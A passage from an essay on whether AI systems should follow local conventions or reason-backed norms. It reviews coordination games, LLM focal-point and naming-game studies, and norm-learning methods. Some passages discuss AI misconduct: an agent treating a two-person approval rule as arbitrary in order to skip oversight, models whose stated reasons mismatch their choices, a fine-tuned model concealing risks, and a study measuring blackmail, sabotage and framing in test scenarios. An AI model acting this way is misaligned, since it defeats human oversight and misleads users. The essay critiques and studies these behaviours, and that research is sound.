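The third step needs care because the best action can vary even when the reason for it doesn't. In a town where no one stops at crossings, a car that brakes sharply may be hit from behind, or may encourage a pedestrian to step in front of a car in the next lane. It may have to slow down earlier or stop somewhere else. The car should still protect the pedestrian, but how it does so depends partly on local practice.

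Mixed norms need both kinds of policy. Outside a school, the car should obey the local speed limit, whatever it is, and go slower still if children are running into the road.

### Too rigid or too lax

An AI can get either kind of norm wrong by holding on to it too tightly or by letting go of it too easily.

| | Too rigid | Too lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Convention** | It treats the convention as a principle. A robot waiter trained in Boston tells diners in a country where people eat with their hands to use a fork. | It treats an arbitrary rule as optional. A car in Boston keeps left because either side would have served as well. |
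| **Reason-backed norm** | It applies the wording where the reason is absent. A moderating system bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. | It treats the principle as a convention. A robot in a care home sees staff hit residents who complain, and concludes that hitting is acceptable there. |

The moderating system is an example from *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). A rule against slurs exists because slurs demean people, but the same word can express pride when members of the group use it among themselves. Hadfield's talk describes a similar mistake. If developers teach an image generator that it is bad to draw only white men, it may apply the rule to a request for German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would know the rule didn't fit that request or would ask what the picture was for.

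The care-home robot makes the most dangerous of these mistakes. Ordinary testing could easily miss it because, when the staff are kind, a robot that copies them behaves just like one that knows hitting hurts.

### Order as coordinated punishment

One proposal for what AI should align to starts from how communities enforce their rules. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that AI agents need *normative competence*. This is the ability to detect what a community sanctions, trace each sanction to the conduct that caused it, and adjust. A list of norms is not enough, because norms change and no list covers every case. Hadfield gives mask wearing during the COVID pandemic as an example of rapid change.

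The essay defines competence mathematically. An agent is competent to within ε if, across a range of communities, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew all their rules and punishments from the start. If the only way to learn a rule is to break it and be punished, ε cannot be zero.

A competent agent can still behave badly, because it may learn which violations nobody notices. The essay therefore adds *normative compliance*, which means following the community's rules even when a violation is unlikely to be punished. The essay measures this by how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would if it followed the community's established pattern. An agent that falsifies customs forms no one checks could score well on competence but badly on compliance.

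The underlying theory comes from an economic model by Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?* Suppose a seller supplies two buyers, A and B, every month. Each pays 10 in advance and each delivery costs the seller 6, so an honest seller makes 4 per delivery, or 16 over two months. (The model also discounts later profits, which this example leaves out.) Now suppose the seller keeps A's money in the first month and delivers nothing:

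| What the buyers do in the second month | First month | Second month | Seller's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A boycotts | 10 + 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Both boycott | 10 + 4 | 0 | 14 |

Cheating is profitable for the seller if buyer A boycotts alone, but not if buyer B joins in. B therefore has to help punish a wrong done to A, and the two buyers have to agree on what counts as a wrong. Neither can see the other's view of what the seller owes, so they need a public standard, which might come from a merchants' guild or the village elders. Several standards could work, so the choice among them is partly arbitrary.

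B joins the boycott because, if B kept buying, everyone would infer that B no longer thought the standard worth enforcing. The boycotts would then end, and the seller could cheat B as well. B will take part only if the standard protects B's own interests well enough, which is why Hadfield and Weingast think a stable standard has to be general and public.

This is a good account of how an AI could learn unfamiliar conventions. An agent can't work out a dress code by thinking about human welfare, but it can learn one by watching who gets turned away at the door. The account works less well for reason-backed norms, as Hadfield and Weingast themselves describe. Suppose A and B belong to an elite and can deter the seller without the help of a third buyer, a peasant called C. The model then allows a standard under which cheating C is not a wrong. An AI seller in that town could be perfectly competent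 and compliant and still cheat C every month.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell are writing about democracies, which they say reflect everyone's equal worth and dignity. Those democratic values would protect C, but they are separate from the model of punishment. They also borrow Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer whose view people use to judge their own conduct. Smith's moral person avoids *deserving* blame, even for acts that nobody would in fact blame. That is close to a reason-backed norm, but the essay's measure of compliance counts only acts that the community classifies as punishable.

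In the talk, Hadfield accepted that the world contains terrible value systems and called this "the human problem". On this view, researchers who installed values they chose themselves would be acting undemocratically. The worry about researchers' power is reasonable, but C would remain unprotected until the people who run the town changed its rules.

### Standards that people could agree on

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) starts by criticizing the usual target of alignment, human preferences, because they change, conflict from one context to another, and sometimes adapt to oppression. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are built out of values, norms and reasons, and so are only evidence of what an AI should aim at.

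"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role and having the people it affects negotiate those standards. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should serve its user without harming others. The paper suggests that current training already reflects such standards to some extent, since a rater who marks one answer as less harmful than another is usually applying a standard for how an assistant should behave, not reporting a personal wish.

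Actually negotiating every detail would be impossible, so developers could often use the standards that people *would* agree to. The proposal is a form of contractualism, a tradition in moral philosophy that bases moral rules on fair agreement. In the version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, a standard must be justifiable to each person on grounds that none could reasonably reject, so majority support is not enough. For example, copyright holders might be entitled to veto a model that reproduced their stories, even if most users said they would enjoy it.

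C could reasonably reject a standard that lets sellers cheat peasants, so this proposal protects C where the model of punishment does not. It helps less with conventions. Fair-minded people would accept driving on either side of the road, so a car in Singapore can't work out which side to use by imagining what they would agree to, and has to find out what other drivers do.

The result also depends heavily on who imagines the agreement. A developer who pictured unusually agreeable peasants could justify almost anything to them. Animals can't negotiate, so their interests count only if someone else raises them.

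The two proposals are compatible, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want systems that learn local norms quickly and keep up as they change. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests combining them. A system would look for norms in collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain, then check whether the people affected could justify each norm to one another. The same paper points out that a system recording only preferences would treat the rejection of slavery as an arbitrary change of taste. The combination suits both targets, because local enforcement shows which conventions are in force, while the search for a justification can expose rules like the one about C. The combined approach is still a research programme, and imagined bargaining is far from a reliable test.

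### Objections

A developer might reply that good imitation already does all this. A model that copies Bostonians in Boston and Singaporeans in Singapore will keep to the correct side in both places without anyone teaching it what a convention is.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) suggests that imitation is less selective than this. In an experiment, a newcomer agent had to answer difficult exam questions with two other agents, which would share their reasoning only if its messages followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others sent only "No response."

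Newcomers that only kept a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rules, even with a leading model. They did better when the researchers added a component that worked out a rule or edited messages to match the group's. But when individual agents also had quirks that nobody enforced, the systems that followed the rule best also tended to copy the most quirks. Systems designed to pay attention to refusals copied somewhat fewer.

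Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents quirks that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. Children in similar experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. The AI systems mostly kept copying, and both their accuracy and their rule-following fell steeply.

All the rules in this experiment were arbitrary, and later models may well learn to ignore the sonnets. Better imitation would still not answer the main point, because a perfect imitator would run people down in the town where drivers do. The developer could tell it to imitate decent people instead, but choosing whom to imitate already requires some view of which local practices are wrong.

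People disagree about which norms rest on reasons, and a developer who sorts norms into two lists may only be recording personal prejudices. But the argument doesn't need a complete list, because driving on the right and not hitting pedestrians are clear cases. Researchers can use the distinction without settling every dispute about it. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses it to design control questions for 14 models, while taking no position on whether moral judgment is separate from other judgments about norms.

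For a doubtful case, an AI can weigh the two possible mistakes. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *r* that a rule has a reason independent of practice. Dropping the rule would do harm *h* if there is such a reason, and keeping it would have a cost *k* if there isn't. Keeping the rule is better when

*r* × *h* > (1 − *r*) × *k*, that is, when *r* > *k*/(*h* + *k*).

If the illness that ash in the maize prevents is 99 times as bad as the trouble of adding the ash, an AI cook should keep adding it as long as there is more than a 1% chance that it helps. A rule that forbids widows to remarry burdens people much more, so the AI would need much stronger evidence before helping to maintain it. If the AI treated every disputed norm as a convention, it would side with whoever controls local practice, so that would not be neutral either.

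An AI can treat the parts of a mixed norm differently, which answers a further objection that two separate targets will rarely apply because most norms are mixed. For example, an AI that manages a fishing fleet should follow each village's own rule about who owns a boat found adrift. But if the strongest family in one village takes any boat it likes, nobody else can count on keeping a boat. That practice doesn't serve the purpose of property, so the AI has no similar reason to help the family take one. The purpose limits which local rules deserve to be followed, and the AI follows whichever of those rules the village practices. These limits will sometimes be hard to draw, but an AI could not draw them at all if it learned each village's rule as an indivisible whole.

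The most worrying objection is that an AI may use the fact that a rule is "merely conventional" as an excuse not to follow it, even if the rule keeps the AI safe. Suppose a company requires two engineers to approve every change that an AI agent makes to its payment system. Requiring three might have worked as well, so the agent could reason that the number is arbitrary and go ahead with one approval.

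Whether a convention applies depends on whether people follow it and rely on it, not on whether another rule would have been as good. The engineers rely on two approvals at weekends too, so an AI that settled for one then would be making the same mistake as a driver who keeps left in Boston.

The approval rule is also a mixed norm. It exists because people need to catch the mistakes of a system whose judgment they can't fully check, and the system could also be wrong about the rule itself. So even if the engineers grew careless and stopped giving second approvals, the agent should not conclude that the rule had lapsed. It should ask someone with the authority to change the rule.

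This reply shows that the excuse is bad, but a model could still use it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found models whose stated reasons did not match their choices, and the word "arbitrary" would give such a model one more excuse to offer. Keeping the distinction out of training would not remove the danger, because human writing is full of people calling rules arbitrary to get out of following them. A developer can at least teach the model that an arbitrary rule may still be binding, and that it should not decide for itself when a safety rule has stopped applying.

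## Whether AI systems arrive at human conventions

Suppose two companies train self-driving cars in separate simulators that have no lane markings. In each simulator, copies of one program drive all the cars and lose points for collisions. After training, the cars in each simulator never collide, but one company's cars keep left and the other's keep right. These are two different equilibria of the driving game. If the two fleets ever share a road, they will crash. A driver from Boston, who keeps right, would be safe only with the second fleet.

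Researchers call this method self-play. It works well in games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss and an equilibrium strategy holds up against any opponent. When players need to match each other's choices, an equilibrium strategy works only with a partner who has settled on the same equilibrium. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* extends the point to fairness. Two developers might each train a population of agents to treat one another fairly, but one population could learn to take turns and the other to equalise what everyone gets. Each population would be in equilibrium on its own, but agents from the two could still end up in destructive conflict when they met.

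### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game for two strangers who cannot communicate. Each chooses one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine identical levers, because two copies that match there get 1 instead of 0.9. A second agent, trained separately, also settles on one of the nine, but nothing makes it choose the same one. The two agents match one time in nine, so their average reward is 0.11. They would do far better choosing the lever that gives 0.9, which both can find because it is the only one with that reward. Separately trained agents should choose that lever even if it gave only 0.12, since that is still more than 0.11.

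Other-play is a training method that leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever. An agent practises with copies of itself, but in every round the program randomly relabels whatever could be swapped without changing the game. One copy's lever 3 may be the other copy's lever 7. During training, an agent that always pulls lever 3 matches its partner only one time in nine, while an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever matches every time. Self-play maximises J(π, π), the payoff of a strategy π when paired with an exact copy, whereas other-play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged.

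Hu and colleagues also tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from separate training runs. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner interpreted the hint as "play your second". *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls such private codes "handshakes". Other-play raised the average score between agents from separate runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents were also trained to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each kind of agent, averaging 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

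These agents are easier for people to play with, but they haven't learned any human conventions. Other-play looks for strategies that work without a convention, and the driving game has no such strategy. If training randomly swaps left and right, the drivers match half the time whatever they do. Suppose the drivers could also both stop and negotiate, for a payoff of 0.6 each. Other-play would have them stop at every encounter, even in a country where everyone already keeps right. Designers also have to tell the method which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and Cui and colleagues note that working these out is computationally hard.

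### Adding a little human data

An earlier method, from Lerer and Peysakhovich's *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), combined self-play with a small number of recorded examples of behavior from the group of people an agent would later have to work with. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, explain that the examples enlarge the basin of attraction of the group's convention, so more starting points lead to it.

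The driving game shows why a few examples can be enough. Suppose copies of a program currently keep right with probability *q*, and training adds a bonus *b* for keeping right, as the recorded drivers did. Keeping right then earns *q* + *b* and keeping left earns 1 − *q*, so training moves the program towards keeping right if *q* is above (1 − *b*)/2. Without a bonus, half the starting values of *q* lead to keeping right. With a bonus of 0.2, 60% of them do, and with a bonus of 1 practically all do. The recordings only have to tip the program towards keeping right, and it can then learn the convention through practice without recordings of every driving situation.

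### Focal points for people and for models

Language models learn from vast amounts of human data, so we might expect them to know what people would choose. Schelling's two strangers in New York managed to meet without an established convention because Grand Central Station at noon stood out to both of them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on focal points like this one and compared them with people.

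The human answers came from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 multiple-choice questions in each city and about 50 participants. For some questions, people simply picked an option. For others, they guessed what a partner would pick or tried to match the partner's choice. Aharon and colleagues put each question to each model 90 times and varied the order of the options.

They measured agreement with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group gave the same answer. If *n* members answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

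CI = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

Suppose 50 people choose among five options, and the options get 30, 10, 5, 3 and 2 votes. Multiplying each count by one less than itself and adding the results gives 870 + 90 + 20 + 6 + 2 = 988, and dividing by 50 × 49 gives an index of 0.40. To compare questions with different numbers of options, the researchers multiply the index by the number of options, which gives 2.0 here. Random choices would average 1, and complete agreement would score 5.

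The main comparison pooled seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, from three families. When the instruction was just to pick, the models agreed with one another more than people did. That isn't much of an achievement, since people who are free to pick what they like have no reason to match. When the task was to coordinate, the models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Three of the Nottingham questions had the largest gaps:

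| Options | People trying to match | Models trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Mostly Saturday night | Split between two answers |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Mostly Florida | Usually whichever came first in the list |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Mostly money | Most often chocolate |

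Some of the models' choices were logical. Many models chose 1979 from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 because it is the only prime number, which few people would notice.

Users can set how long OpenAI's GPT-oss models reason, and higher settings left agreement unchanged or made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first item on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the order. Focal points probably work because they occur to everyone quickly, and a long search turns up rival candidates. At the highest setting, for example, the model sometimes chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year.

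That answer came from a version of the prompt that asked the model to think as a person from Nottingham paired with another person from Nottingham. Despite such cases, this "culture" prompt raised the models' agreement to the human level or above in both cities. On the question about times of the week, they chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 out of 5. But the improvement may come partly from being told that the partner was human. The standard instructions had told each model that its partner was another language model, so a model that chose chocolate was not necessarily wrong about people.

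The culture prompt did not help with the question about Florida. A different prompt, which recommended the option most unlike the others, raised the models' score to 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88. The models reached that score by choosing Ontario, the only option outside the United States. A person who chose Florida and a model that chose Ontario would not match, though each would do well in its own group. A high score therefore doesn't show that models have found the human focal point.

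Aharon and colleagues tested this more directly by mixing people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model. When the task was to coordinate, the model's answers lowered the normalised index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, they lowered it by 0.09 and 0.49.

The same model did better in a bargaining game in which two players, without communicating, divide disks on a board. A player gets a disk's value if both assign it to that player, and both receive a penalty if they disagree. Pairs of students earned a combined total of 51.5 over ten boards. When the researchers replaced one student in each pair with the model, the total rose to about 61. The model behaved much like a program that gives each disk to the nearer player, a rule people can guess from the board without local knowledge of Nottingham.

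### Partners from the same company and from others

Companies often run many copies of one model, and these copies might coordinate because they reason in the same way. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that their partner was the same model and had them play single rounds without communicating. A score of 1 means the best joint result, and 0 means the result of the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. In the driving game, that equilibrium is for both drivers to choose a side of the road by tossing a coin. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four.

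Smaller open-weight models often did well when they had to match but badly when they had to do different things, as in the dropped phone call example. If two copies each ring back 90% of the time, they do different things only 18% of the time, compared with 50% for people who toss coins, so they would score (0.18 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.64. Several models scored below −0.5 in games of this type. Groups of four to six copies also did much worse than pairs, though Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of those games because of the cost.

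Models from different developers can't rely on thinking alike. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), models play a signaling game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to say which it is. They win 10 if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can pay 5 to remove the wall that blocks Bob's view. If they share a code for the light, they earn 10 by using it. Without one, Bob would be right only half the time and they would average 0, so Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees them 5.

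In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option and used it for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention and guessed wrong. Like the two sextons, each used a workable code that the other didn't share. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

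When models wrote programs to play for them, many of the programs relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but reverses them in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*. In a version of the lever game, one lever paid 1.01 and a big red arrow marked another, so either feature could have served as a focal point. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, and the other models sometimes chose one and sometimes the other.

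Newer models were not consistently better. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

A short written principle helped more. Hayler and colleagues told both players to avoid any signaling convention that an equivalent one could replace, and models that had risked signaling with the light now consistently removed the wall. The principle expresses the same idea as other-play and has a similar drawback. In games where the players had time to build a convention together, they kept taking the safe option instead. Avoiding arbitrary conventions makes sense for strangers who don't have one yet, but not in Boston, where everyone already keeps right.

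### Conventions that models make themselves

Models can build conventions of their own when they play repeatedly and have access to past results. In the naming game, randomly paired members of a population each choose a name for something and succeed if the names match. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* with groups of 24 agents, all running the same model. Each agent chose from ten letters, won 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents had access to only their last five encounters and were not told that they belonged to a group.

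At first the agents rarely matched, but with three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Each round had as many encounters as there were agents. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Different runs could settle on different letters, but they settled on some far more often than others. When agents had the whole alphabet to choose from, they always settled on A, which individual agents already preferred. More surprisingly, when the only options were Q and M, agents with no history chose each about equally often, yet with two of the models all 40 groups settled on M.

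The bias arose from how agents responded to their past encounters. After one encounter, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated its letter if it had matched and switched if it hadn't, whether the letter was Q or M. After two mismatches in a row, agents favored M. An agent that had played M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Such small differences accumulated until the whole group used M. Testing agents individually, before they had met any others, would not have revealed this bias.

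The researchers also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The table shows how many it took.

| Model | Groups that settled on M, out of 40 | Agents needed to overturn Q | Agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | None | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
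| Llama 2 | 36 | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

Llama 3.1 agents that began with a convention of using Q abandoned it without any outside pressure. At the other extreme, it took a majority to overturn a convention of using M among Llama 2 agents. Claude's split of 26 to 14 is weaker evidence of bias, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with pairs of words, using simulations built from four models' measured tendencies. Chance mattered less as groups grew. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, then 98%, and finally 100% in the largest groups. On O'Connor's measure, the arbitrariness of the choice fell from 0.95 bits to 0, although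 either word would have worked equally well at every group size. The word that groups favoured also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents favoured "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his", though individual agents of all four models had started with nearly the same preferences.

However, large groups of models don't always agree. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which models agreed on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a certain size, which varied by model.

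### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions arose spontaneously. Language models are trained on the scientific literature, so they may be reproducing a known result. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the instructions to a range of models, most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating whatever had worked. Many also predicted that play would converge on one choice. Another objection is that the experiment's code has agents drop all their other words after a match, which makes another match on the same word more likely.

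In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models were describing a two-player game. When asked, every model they tested said it faced a single opponent. In a population, the advice to stick with the first success would hinder agreement, because different pairs succeed with different words at first. Agents following a script would also have ignored the committed minorities, and Llama 3.1 would not have abandoned Q by itself. The code's rule of dropping unused words treats every word alike, so it can't explain why M beats Q.

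The reply is convincing about the bias, since the models could not have learned to prefer M from any published result. It is less convincing about spontaneity, because models trained on thousands of accounts of people copying what works do not show how a convention could arise among agents that know nothing about conventions. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that a similar problem arises with people, as economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than others do. For anyone deploying these systems, it makes little difference whether the agents invented the process or learned it from training data, because they end up with a shared convention that nobody chose.

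### When AI systems change the practice

AI systems can follow a human convention, miss it or create their own, and once they are widely used they can change the practice they are supposed to track. Suppose 70% of the people in a company end their emails with "Best wishes" and the rest with "Kind regards". The company introduces an assistant that writes half of all emails and always uses "Kind regards". Only 35% of emails now end with "Best wishes", although nobody has changed their habits. A system that learns the local convention by counting emails would now learn "Kind regards", and new employees might well do the same.

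The assistant's choice could come from a bias like the one towards M, in which case a company that bought a different model might end up with a different custom. This hardly matters for email. But pedestrians in a city full of robotaxis may get used to cars that always stop for them, and then step out in front of a human driver who doesn't.

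## Training a model on conventions and on reasons

A rater in Boston and a rater in Singapore both see an answer that tells a driver to keep left. The Boston rater marks it as dangerous and the Singapore rater marks it as correct, and both are right about their local roads. If a developer mixes their ratings without recording where each came from, the model gets contradictory feedback on a question that has a clear answer in each place.

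Suppose 70% of the cases in a training set come from a region that drives on the right and 30% from one that drives on the left. A model that always answers "right" is correct 70% of the time. A model that matches the training set by answering "right" at random in 70% of cases is correct only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Collecting more cases in the same proportions wouldn't help. But a model that takes the region as an input can be correct every time, and one that has to guess the region and gets it wrong 10% of the time is still correct 90% of the time.

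Now suppose raters disagree about whether a video with flashing lights could hurt a viewer. The answer doesn't depend on where the rater lives, so they are all answering the same question, and pooling their judgments can help. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 raters is right about 92% of the time.

Pooling raters' judgments fails when most of them lack the same piece of knowledge. Nine out of ten might see nothing wrong with a video, while the tenth has epilepsy and knows that it could cause a seizure. A majority vote would label the video harmless and discard the tenth rater's reason for disagreeing. A larger group with the same proportions would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

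Real disagreements about harm seem to follow patterns that independent mistakes would not. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that raters' ethnicity, sexual orientation and politics helped to predict how much weight they gave to harm to children. The result of a vote therefore depends partly on whom the developer hired, though the finding doesn't show which raters were right.

One remedy is to collect reasons as well as verdicts. *Beyond Preferences* (2026, not the similarly titled paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) builds a list of principles for a model from people's stated reasons and general values. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred this list to one from an earlier method. Models trained on the two lists had similar benchmark scores, but the one trained on the new list emphasized ethics and safety more.

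Sorting raters by country doesn't settle every convention either. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that country explained more of the variation in people's judgments about norms than age or gender did, but people agreed least about situations in their own country. Developers can also ask about conventions and reason-backed norms separately. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), local raters judged whether an answer was safe and, separately, whether it was appropriate in their culture. These questions are close to that distinction but don't match it exactly, because the second covered breaches of moral standards as well as etiquette.

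### Inferring rules from what people do

Newcomers to a place can often work out its rules by watching people. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a program that does this in a simulated orchard beside a river. Three experienced agents collect apples there and follow five norms, such as staying off apple patches in other agents' territory and, for agents with the role of cleaner, cleaning the river when it gets too dirty. A newcomer watches them and considers 68 possible norms:

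1. It starts by giving each possible norm a low probability.
2. For each norm, it works out how agents who want apples would behave if that norm were in force.
3. It compares this with what the agents actually do, and raises or lowers the norm's probability using Bayes' rule.
4. It follows any norm whose probability passes a threshold.

This can work quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the newcomer gives the territory norm a 5% chance of being in force. It expects a hungry agent to leave a neighbour's apple alone 95% of the time if the norm is in force, but only 20% of the time if it isn't. Each time a hungry agent leaves an apple, the odds in favour of the norm rise by a factor of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. The probability rises from 5% to 20%, then 54%, 85% and, after the fourth apple, 96%. An agent that isn't hungry would leave the apple anyway, so its behaviour is hardly evidence.

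If an agent then takes an apple, the odds that the norm is in force change by a factor of 0.05/0.80 = 1/16, and the probability falls to 63%. Suppose the others then chase the thief away. They would do this 60% of the time if the norm were in force and 5% of the time otherwise, so the odds rise by a factor of 12 and the probability goes back up to 95%. Oldenburg and Tan did not include sanctions in their experiments, but they propose adding them because a sanction is evidence that a norm exists as well as a motive to obey it.

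The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error can need millions. It had trouble with a rule that farmers must pay cleaners in apples. The farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that the rule didn't exist.

The newcomer also learned many rules that didn't exist. When all five norms were in force, it found 83% of them on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For example, the cleaners never let the river get very dirty, so the newcomer inferred that agents were forbidden to move when the river was very dirty.

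This method suits conventions because it estimates what people in a place do, like *p* in the driving game. It works just as well for a harmful norm. If the agents all refused to share food with a starving neighbour, the newcomer would conclude after a few refusals that sharing was forbidden, and it would stop sharing too. In another experiment, three agents began with no norms and converged on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. Oldenburg and Tan think this happened because they had built in a penalty for breaking any norm an agent believed in, and they note that such a penalty can also stabilise harmful norms.

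*Follow the Norm* (2026) found a similar hazard in language models fine-tuned on a community's own writing. After training on data from a community that broke norms, a LLaMA model concealed a risk that the original model would have exposed, and its explanations now cited loyalty to the user and the danger of a backlash. The model had learned these new reasons from the same data, so a developer could not have relied on them to correct what it had learned from the community.

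### Asking an institution

Watching people is a slow way to learn about rare situations, and it can't settle questions that the community hasn't yet decided. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose Model Specification Institutions, new bodies that an AI could learn from and consult. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a document of standards. The institution would then produce labelled examples and a scoring program that developers could use in training. It would also answer questions from AI agents as they work, either by asking a human jury or by predicting its decision. It would regularly check those predictions against real decisions.

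In one of the essay's examples, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local official urges it to drop one that opposed the official's re-election. A retailers' association could set up an institution whose standards forbid giving in to political pressure, and the agent could apply that rule on its own. If the official instead accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent might have to ask whether a court had confirmed the accusation.

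The other half of the proposal is to build normative competence by training agents in many communities with different rules, so that they learn how to find out which rules apply. An agent should learn from sanctions, look for authoritative sources, and distinguish breaking a rule by mistake from breaking it deliberately to contest it. If people drive on the left in half of the simulated towns and on the right in the other half, an agent that always keeps right does well in only half of them. Training therefore favours an agent that first finds out which side people use.

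This is a promising way to teach conventions, though the essay reports no experiments. A live service could announce a change like Sweden's on the morning it happened, without anyone retraining the model. But the training also has to deal with towns where drivers run people down. The essay defines an agent's reward as its material gains minus the sanctions it can expect, so if a town punishes drivers for stopping, the agent learns not to stop. An institution controlled by the town's drivers would also advise it not to stop.

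The essay relies on democratic procedures to prevent this. In its proposal, those procedures, not AI developers, determine who sits on the juries, and some matters are left to law instead of voluntary associations. This gives more people a say, but a jury can outvote the rater with epilepsy just as a panel of paid raters can.

### Principles that come with reasons

Developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in 2026. It explains the reasons behind the company's intentions, and Anthropic expects these explanations to make training more likely to produce good values.

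The company's researchers had some evidence for this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where an AI agent could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained copies of the model on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy did one of these things. The sizes of the sets are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

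| Examples used in training | Size | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI acts well in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI acts well and discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most impressive, because in those examples the AI only gave advice and never had to resist temptation itself. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

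However, to produce the best set of examples, which included reasons, the researchers had told the model to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. Those instructions, rather than the reasons, could account for some of the improvement.

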